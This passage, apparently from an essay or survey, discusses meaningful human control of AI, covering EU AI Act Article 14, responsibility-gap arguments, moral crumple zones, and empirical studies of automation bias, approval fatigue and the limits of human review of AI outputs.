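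The legal category is narrower than the ethical one because the list of high-risk purposes is closed. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider, usually the developer, intends. A stand-alone system with an unlisted purpose isn't high-risk in law, however much harm it could do, until the Commission changes the list. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that the Act mostly regulates indirectly, through their own safety laws.

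### What Article 14 requires

For high-risk systems, the Act turns the idea of human control into a duty of design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider must build in suitable measures, or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

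- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver can therefore apply in some of the cases where a second confirmation matters most, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

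### What the Act leaves out, and when it applies

The Act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the wording). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, this is because the EU treaties protect the member states' role in these matters and public international law already governs defence. The EU's main law on human oversight of AI therefore doesn't apply to weapons, where the demand for meaningful human control began.

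The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same program to an army and to an electricity supplier, the supplier can't rely on the army's exemption. The line is harder to draw in police work because, as Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out, national security is hard to separate from public security. Software used to find terrorism suspects could plausibly serve either purpose, and the Act's duties depend on which one it serves.

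The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them that July, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates in the EU's Official Journal are **2 December 2027** for the Annex III uses and **2 August 2028** for regulated products and their safety components. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready.

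Many older systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. A high-risk system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and a manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A parole-scoring system bought by a state would therefore come under Article 14 eventually, but a private employer's old hiring software might never have to comply.

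### Whether effective oversight is meaningful control

The Act has the same logical form as the prerequisite claim, but its standard is legal rather than ethical. Using a system that the law classes as high-risk is lawful only if people can oversee it effectively. Effective oversight and meaningful control overlap a good deal, since both require people to understand a system's limits and be able to act on that understanding. A recital, which is an explanatory passage accompanying the Act, adds that overseers should have the necessary "competence, training and authority", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This is close to the requirement that people's responsibility shouldn't exceed their authority, and that their authority shouldn't exceed their ability.

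Still, a system can satisfy Article 14 without meeting either of the two conditions for meaningful control. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which cover many of the moral reasons a system must track. But it regulates what overseers can do more than how the system behaves. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring accuracy and robustness. Even so, a parole score could be accurate on average and open to override, yet leave out a prisoner's recent recovery from addiction.

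Tracing requires someone who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. Article 14 covers only understanding the system. A parole officer could pass a course on the score's limits and still believe that the software company is responsible for any mistake. The company might have met all its own duties and consider her responsible for the decision.

The legal standard is also hard to test. Under *Article 14*, overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, is an unsolved problem. An inspector can check that a parole office has a manual, a training record and an override button, but to find out whether officers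 would override a wrong score, she would have to give them wrong scores and see what they did.

Article 14 is stricter than meaningful control in one respect. Under the article, people should be able to intervene or stop the system, but a machine that nobody can stop may still meet the tracking and tracing conditions if it runs briefly and within tight limits. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow such machines. If regulators read the article strictly, however, they could forbid a grid controller that isolates a fault in milliseconds, even if its engineers had tested it thoroughly and accepted responsibility for what it does.

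## The argument from responsibility

The prerequisite claim could cost lives in the hospital with the dosing program. One possible justification for this cost is that somebody ought to answer for the grave harm a machine does. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People may use a system that can do grave harm only if they could fairly hold somebody responsible for that harm.
2. They can fairly hold somebody responsible only if she had control over what happened.
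3. If a high-risk system isn't under meaningful human control, nobody has that control.
4. So people may use a high-risk system only if it is under meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises come from different authors.

The link between responsibility and control comes from Matthias. On his account, a person is responsible only if he knows the relevant facts, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives. An operating manual gives the user this kind of control by telling him what the device will do. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. If a machine keeps learning after delivery, no manual can describe everything it will do. But Matthias didn't conclude that people should stop using such machines, so he accepted the second premise without accepting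 the fourth line.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, supplied the first premise, though only for war. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds nobody to put on trial here:

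- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, as she does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, her orders don't determine what it does.
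- **The machine** can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people take seriously, and no existing weapon comes close.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed tracking and tracing, their conditions for control, partly to prevent such responsibility gaps. This suggests the third premise, that nobody is responsible without this kind of control.

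The argument from responsibility is meant to hold in principle, as Robillard (2017) points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* before rejecting it. Worries about the spread of weapons or their abuse by governments depend on circumstances, and better policy might remove them, but a responsibility gap that comes with the technology itself would remain.

### What people mean by "responsible"

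Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that this hides different problems. They distinguish blame, two kinds of answerability, and the duty to prevent harm. Legal liability overlaps with blame but can exist without it, so the table lists it separately.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap can arise |
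|---|---|---|
| Blame | Somebody did wrong and has no excuse | No single person could have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Answerability to other people | Somebody can explain her reasons when asked | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from software |
| Answerability to the public | Officials explain their decisions and may face consequences | A contractor won't disclose why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
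| Duty to prevent harm | Somebody knows her obligations and is able and motivated to meet them | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on users aren't her concern |
| Legal liability | Somebody owes compensation or faces a legal penalty | A victim can't prove that anyone was negligent |

Whether responsibility requires control depends on the kind of responsibility, and liability often doesn't require it. For example, Veluwenkamp mentions a proposal to hold drivers of self-driving cars collectively responsible through a compulsory tax or insurance. Victims would be compensated without anyone having controlled the cars.

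If compensation were all that mattered, the argument would fail at its second premise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give good reasons for wanting more than compensation. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to take care. Liability also requires provable harm, so it does nothing about a reckless engineer who happens not to hurt anybody.

Answerability mainly requires understanding. A doctor can explain why she relied on a program, and what she knew about its errors, even if she couldn't have changed its output. Blame and the duty to prevent harm require control more directly, because it is unfair to blame someone for harm she couldn't affect, and pointless to give her a duty to prevent it.

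These differences also limit what the five principles contribute. Explicability supports the demand that someone be answerable, but the 2018 paper does not include the premise that this person must have had control.

### Harm with nobody to blame

Sparrow gives two kinds of reason why somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. The first concerns respect. He thinks that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. The second concerns consequences, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them.

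Sparrow makes an exception for accidents. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a particular death, which he calls regrettable but inevitable. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and puts anti-personnel mines in the same class.

Accidents that are nobody's fault are common outside war too. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. That loss is only financial, but bridges sometimes collapse and kill people even though their engineers did everything anyone could reasonably ask.

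In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) use this kind of comparison to defend autonomous weapons, and argue that responsibility isn't the crucial moral question about them. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, they think a society that adopts a risky technology must reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person. On this view, if engineers have made failures as rare as the technology allows, nobody has suffered an injustice, even if no one is to blame for the remaining deaths. The obligation to each person means that saving more lives overall doesn't justify making anyone carry an unfair share of the danger.

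Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise two difficulties. First, engineers have well-established standards of care for bridges, but what counts as reasonable care for AI is still in dispute. Second, setting the threshold at what is technically feasible leaves the decision to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem with doctors and have moved away from relying only on professional opinion to decide what counts as negligence.

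Both difficulties concern how to set the threshold and who should set it. Neither implies that someone must be to blame for every death, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable.

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may exist without being a problem. According to a reply whose abstract is in Oxford University's research archive, this makes no more sense than calamities that don't bother anyone. The objection is partly about words, because if "gap" means that something is missing that should be there, every gap is bad by definition. Königs could drop the word and say that nobody is responsible for certain harms and nobody needs to be. That would leave open whether he is right about a particular harm.

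Some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which every option means a serious moral loss. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient the doctor chooses, she may feel guilty for years, though she did nothing wrong. People already pass such choices to others, but that only moves the burden to someone else. A machine could make the decision without suffering from it, but Danaher thinks we gain this benefit only if we accept that some responsibility gaps are good.

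This is persuasive in the ventilator case, because neither choice would have been wrong. It doesn't apply to the bombing of prisoners, which was wrong and had an obvious alternative. Even in the hospital, somebody has to answer for the rule the machine follows and for the decision to buy only one ventilator. Otherwise an institution could call any unpopular decision tragic and refuse to discuss it.

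The premise that every grave harm requires someone to blame is therefore too strong. A more defensible premise is that somebody must have the duty to prevent *avoidable* harm and must answer for how they carried it out. This would also give the relatives much of what Sparrow thinks they deserve. "We took every reasonable precaution, and here is what happened" can be an acceptable answer if it is true and somebody can know that it is.

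### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that people can become responsible for what they don't control by accepting that responsibility beforehand. They called this a "moral gambit", which Chomanski (2023) sets out and criticises in *A Moral Bind?*. People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that, despite their precautions, it may do things nobody foresaw. On this view, if they go ahead, they willingly accept moral responsibility for those things too, as individuals and not just as holders of an office.

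Taddeo and Blanchard attach conditions to make the gambit fair. People must be able to understand how the system works, the decision-makers must be well informed, and there must be audits and remedies for mistakes. They also restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the officer would be risking other people's lives.

Suppose an officer deploys a machine that disables suspicious vehicles at a checkpoint. One night it disables an ambulance, for reasons nobody anticipated, and the patient's condition gets much worse. The officer had accepted responsibility in advance, so on this view she is responsible.

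It is fair to blame the officer because she chose to deploy a machine that she knew to be unpredictable. She could have refused, so she controlled that decision. Her acceptance of the blame doesn't make it fair, since it would be absurd to blame me for an earthquake even if I had volunteered beforehand to take the blame. Her acceptance matters mainly as evidence that she knew about the risk. The gambit is therefore compatible with the premise that responsibility requires control, but it places the control earlier, as tracing does for the drunk driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think that a properly trained commander can be to blame for unlawful deaths if she knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission.

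Luck is a further problem. If two officers take the same precautions and the same risk, and only one of their machines stops an ambulance, it seems unfair to blame that officer much more than the other. It would be fairer to judge both on the decision to deploy. The acceptance also may not be fully voluntary in an army, where refusing may end a career.

Chomanski has doubts about the argument himself, because armed forces seldom punish their own members. The Pentagon, for example, penalised nobody for a mistaken drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In the American system, commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even though an investigation might call their own judgement into question. An officer who formally accepts responsibility may therefore have little to fear, in which case the prospect of blame will not make her more careful.

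If armies did enforce accountability, the opposite problem might appear, with officers leaving useful machines unused for fear of blame. Chomanski takes an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1980s Henry Miller led the FDA team reviewing a new form of insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, while the average review took over two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

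One anecdote about drug regulation is weak evidence about armies, and Chomanski concedes that soldiers may tolerate more risk than regulators do. The point also applies to civilian systems. People ought to answer both for harm a program does and for harm it would have prevented, because a hospital that blames staff only for the first will use the program too little.

### Whether somebody is responsible anyway

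Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the problem into three groups: scepticism that the gaps exist, acceptance without much concern, and acceptance with concern. The sceptics deny the third premise. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and so can be responsible, as commander, for the harm. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with the new machines.

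Sparrow would answer a view like Himmelreich's with his comparison to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their commander doesn't fully control them, but they are too immature to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow thinks that if they kill civilians, nobody is properly responsible for the deaths. Most people would still blame the commander severely for sending children to fight. She may not be responsible for each killing as if she had fired the shot, but she is responsible for creating the danger, so the victims' families know whom to accuse.

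The comparison also applies only to machines with a good deal of autonomy. Sparrow had in mind systems that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. He accepted that the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 were similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he was willing to hold the commander responsible for them.

A responsibility gap can arise much more easily when many people share the work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a driver who relies on one company's driving system, which uses a second company's software and perhaps a third company's learning component. Other drivers supply data, and separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies had the same problem long before AI, so it does not require highly autonomous machines. Herbert, the recruitment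 manager in Kozlovski's 2025 paper, is in a similar position because he relied in good faith on software that someone else had accredited.

The third premise is most plausible here, because the knowledge that could have prevented the harm and the power to act on it belong to different people. Tracing is a direct remedy because it requires an organisation to ensure that at least one person has both understanding and a sense of responsibility.

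Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp went further than the other sceptics in 2023, arguing that there are no responsibility gaps at all. Either a harm is blameless, or a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame for it. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour is too poor to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a car can't recognise pedestrians outside marked crossings. Even if the maker is clearly to blame, pedestrians remain in danger until the car can recognise them there.

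Meaningful human control would still matter if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp were right. Veluwenkamp had already written in 2022 that it is needed even if responsibility gaps don't exist, because it should ensure that the *correct* person has the control that makes someone responsible. But the reason for demanding it would change from making sure somebody can be blamed to making sure the right people can keep the risk down.

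The third premise, as it stands, also faces a counterexample. A commander who knows that a weapon is erratic but releases it over a town anyway is plainly to blame, like the man who fires a gun blindly into the air, even though the weapon fails the tracking condition. Responsibility can therefore exist without tracking, provided that somebody understood what the system was like and chose to use it.

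### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having had little real control over what happened. This person is often the nearest operator. The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash and absorb the force, so that the people inside are safer. Similarly, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

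A person can be in this position even if she makes the final decision. Sparrow describes research on fighter aircraft in which software interprets the radar data and shows the pilot icons labelled as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but can't check the labels in time. If a label is wrong and she shoots down a friendly aircraft, an inquiry that looks only at who fired will blame her.

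The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear case. The car was driving itself when its sensing system failed and it hit a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who was supposed to take over. The car would have responded if she had braked, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to treating her as the only person in control. Uber had chosen to test features that weren't yet safe on public roads, and the Arizona authorities had made the tests possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. They argue that Uber and the authorities both deserve some of the blame, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

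Moral crumple zones are a serious objection to token oversight, though not to human control in general. If the law demands a human controller, companies will supply one, and she will take the blame. Oversight is token if, for example, the operator of a C-RAM gun has half a second to override it and every shot is then treated as her decision.

Blaming an operator for what a system did is unfair if she couldn't steer it. This unfairness doesn't count against meaningful human control, because it depends on the same premise as the argument from responsibility, that people are responsible only for what they can control. Anyone who objects to her treatment has a reason to give her real control or to hold someone else responsible, and meaningful human control requires one or the other.

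Tracing is supposed to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. A cynical company could try to satisfy the 2018 version by sending a junior employee on a course, warning her that she will be blamed, and giving her no power to change anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version rules this out by also requiring that she have the "capacity to comply with" her role. An organisation can check this before anything goes wrong by staging realistic failures and asking what she could have done about each, with the time and information she had. If she could have done nothing, the responsibility belongs with whoever gave her the role.

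### The version that survives

With these corrections, the argument becomes:

1. People may expose others to grave harm from a machine only if somebody has the duty to prevent avoidable harm and must answer for how she carries it out.
2. She can fairly have that duty only if she understands the system's limits and has the power to restrict, change or stop its use.
3. So people may use a high-risk system only if somebody has this understanding and power, and knows that she will have to answer for how she uses them.

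This conclusion is close to the tracing condition, but it requires power as well as understanding. It excludes arrangements in which an insurer pays for harm that nobody explains, or in which an operator is there only to take the blame. It doesn't require someone to be at fault for every death or to approve every action.

The person's understanding also has to stay up to date, which is difficult if the machine keeps changing. Wood proposes excluding all systems that learn while in use, but people could instead let them learn only within tested limits and withdraw them when they exceed those limits.

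The surviving argument doesn't establish the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The commander with the erratic weapon can answer for what she did, and a court can convict her, but neither prevents the deaths in the town. To justify the condition, one has to argue that meeting it prevents harm, or that people are owed it for some other reason.

It is less clear whether the conclusion holds without exception. The hospital could probably meet the requirement for the dosing program by testing it thoroughly and putting a pharmacist in charge, with the authority to withdraw it. But suppose this were impossible, and the program still halved every patient's risk of a fatal overdose. It would be hard to justify making patients accept the higher risk so that somebody could be held responsible if they died. For a system like this, the argument seems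 to make control a strong default rather than a prerequisite.

The argument is stronger when the people at risk don't benefit from the system. A prisoner denied parole because of a risk score, or a villager living near a military target, may gain nothing from the system's better average performance. Their demand that somebody be able to prevent mistakes and answer for them is much harder to outweigh, so in these cases the argument comes close to supporting the prerequisite claim.

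How close a substitute can come to a responsible person depends partly on what responsibility is for. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older disputes about the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. People who think justified resentment is an essential part of taking a wrong seriously will see a real loss when there is nobody to resent, even if the machine saves lives. But someone who values blame mainly because it makes people more careful will accept a substitute that works as well. Better machines won't settle that disagreement, although insisting on a responsible person may then mean giving up more of their benefits, such as lives saved.

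## The argument from preventing harm, and how well people supervise machines

Another argument for human control is that it prevents harm in the first place, whoever would have to answer for it afterwards:

1. High-risk systems sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee.
2. People can notice and correct such failures.
3. So human control lowers expected harm.

Expected harm is the average harm over many uses, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to its probability and its size. If the argument works, it supports the tracking condition, which the argument from responsibility could not establish. It also fits the 2018 principle of non-maleficence, since Floridi and colleagues want people to prevent harm from unpredictable machine behaviour. However, they don't claim that supervision would prevent such harm.

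The first premise is hard to dispute, and people sometimes notice what a machine has missed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. At one point the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one type of structure and away from another. The agents then found and corrected a bias in how they collected data.

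But the second premise is only that people *can* do this, and the conclusion depends on how often they do. In the same experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, and other agents caught some of the rest. The person also introduced a few errors, mostly slips and inaccurate estimates. Human control lowers expected harm only if the corrections outweigh the new mistakes.

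### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a hospital's dosing program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A pharmacist reviews every dose and catches 30% of the errors, so 140 remain. She also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct doses, which adds 98 errors. The total is now 238, so the patients would have been safer without her review.

The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Out of *N* decisions, she removes *Nec* errors and adds *N*(1 − *e*)*w*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*, or

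c/w > (1 − e)/e

With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49, but the pharmacist's ratio is only 30. The table shows how the requirement changes with the quality of the machine.

| Machine's error rate | Ratio c/w that review must exceed | Catch rate needed if w is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 2% | 49 | 49% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 199 | Impossible |

The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a human supervisor to improve on its decisions, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overrule by mistake. A pharmacist whose checks were useful when the hospital bought the program may do net harm after an upgrade, even if she checks its decisions as well as before.

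*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer has to tell signs of a real problem from ordinary variation. If she intervenes on weaker signs, she will usually catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions, so being more suspicious isn't enough. Better information can help her catch more errors without that drawback.

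Showing her fewer cases also helps. Suppose the program flags 500 doses as uncertain, including 100 of the 200 errors. The error rate among the flagged doses is 20%, so the ratio she needs falls to 4. If she performs as before, she catches 30 errors and wrongly overturns 4 correct doses, leaving 174 errors in total. She now prevents more errors than she introduces, but only because the program is fairly good at flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong.

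So far the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed machine error costs *L* and a wrongful overturn costs *K*, the condition becomes

c/w > (K/L) × (1 − e)/e

Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful overturn, perhaps because a missed overdose can kill while an unnecessary change only delays recovery. The threshold then falls from 49 to 4.9, and reviewing all 10,000 doses is worthwhile because the pharmacist prevents 600 units of harm and causes 98. In other settings, a wrongful overturn can do more harm than a missed error. For example, an engineer who wrongly stops a grid controller from disconnecting one district might black out a whole region.

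Machine errors also differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose two of the 200 errors are disasters that cause 1,000 units of harm each, while the other 198 cause one unit each. A reviewer who catches only the two disasters has a catch rate of 1% and prevents 2,000 units of harm. A second reviewer who catches 60 minor errors but misses both disasters has a catch rate of 30%, and does more harm than good if she also wrongly overturns 98 correct decisions. An organisation that measures only the average catch rate would prefer the second reviewer.

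### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers can measure errors of commission by counting how often people give up a correct judgement after seeing a wrong output, a method that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes for pathologists. This separates the machine's influence from mistakes that people would have made anyway.

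The influence can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

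People seem to become less careful when a machine is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for modern AI, a better machine is harder to review because there are fewer errors to find and people find a smaller share of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

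Attention also declines when people have to check too much. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, often ask the user to approve each step, and a session can involve hundreds of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing agents' records because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both describe such "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

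In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in ordinary work. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviewers' experience. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything.

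This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reviewers were checking less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents improved, it was reasonable for the reviewers to approve more of their work and comment on it less.

People can also lose the skills they need to take over. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, give the example of Air France flight 447, whose crew could neither work out what had gone wrong nor recover when the plane's systems failed in 2009.

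Recent medical evidence conflicts on whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study in which doctors' rate of detecting growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They compared 13 doctors' results in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using the software, and returned to roughly their old level when the researchers removed it.

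The Norwegian trial is reassuring but small. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and the statistical uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest loss of skill. The doctors also used AI for only a limited period before going back to working without it, so the trial didn't measure the effect of ten years of constant use.

### Experiments on human oversight

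Doubts about oversight were well established before these experiments. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance about flawed systems. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people alone were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

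The question still matters a great deal in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

A randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan tested whether training protects people from bad advice. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

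About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Three of the six cases had planted errors, so if performance on the other three was unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the overall loss. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own, but it does show that a training course alone isn't an adequate safeguard.

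A later trial tested a change to what doctors see. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and ChatGPT's recommendations, again with three serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which came from three other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The result is promising, but it depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

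Soldiers may be less easily misled than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young civilians with some university education who had done the same task in 2022. These civilians came from a nine-country sample of 9,000 people. Horowitz and Kahn had used that sample in 2024 to show that automation bias depends on people's experience with AI, in a pattern resembling the overconfidence of beginners.

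In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates for rounds with wrong advice alone were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Military education may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point. The task was also a survey exercise for course credit, without the pressure of combat.

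Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This is weak evidence that people distrust algorithms, because the figure seems to count people as rejecting the advice whenever they kept their first answer, even if that answer already agreed with it.

Other studies provide better evidence of wrongful overturns. In an experiment with 373 people, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected an AI's accusations when it made them with confidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges often overrule algorithms too. In one 2025 study, a minority of judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which isn't a particularly good predictor of pretrial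 misconduct.

Overturns can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a case from Kentucky in which judges overruled low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An average value of *w* would not show whether one group bears most of the reviewer's mistakes.

Restricting what an overseer can do may improve safety, but it weakens one of the reasons for having one. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people videos of a delivery drone in ten emergencies and gave them seven seconds each time to choose what the drone should do. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, the remaining actions always included the right one.

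People with a single option made better decisions, but felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two options did no better than those with six, so safety improved only when the person had no real choice. Their feeling seems accurate here, although people can sometimes feel less responsible than they are. An employer who blamed such a person would be using her as a moral crumple zone.

All this evidence shares a weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight. A doctor who reads six invented cases has no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. The experiments are good evidence that people often miss errors, but they can't give the values of *c* and *w* for a particular hospital.

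### Supervising a machine or working with it

Tsamados and colleagues think the trouble lies partly in the human's job. Under *supervisory control*, a person plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Tsamados and colleagues call this "negative control" because the person acts mainly to correct the machine when something goes wrong. She has little to do while it works well, so she loses track of the situation and is badly prepared when she has to act.

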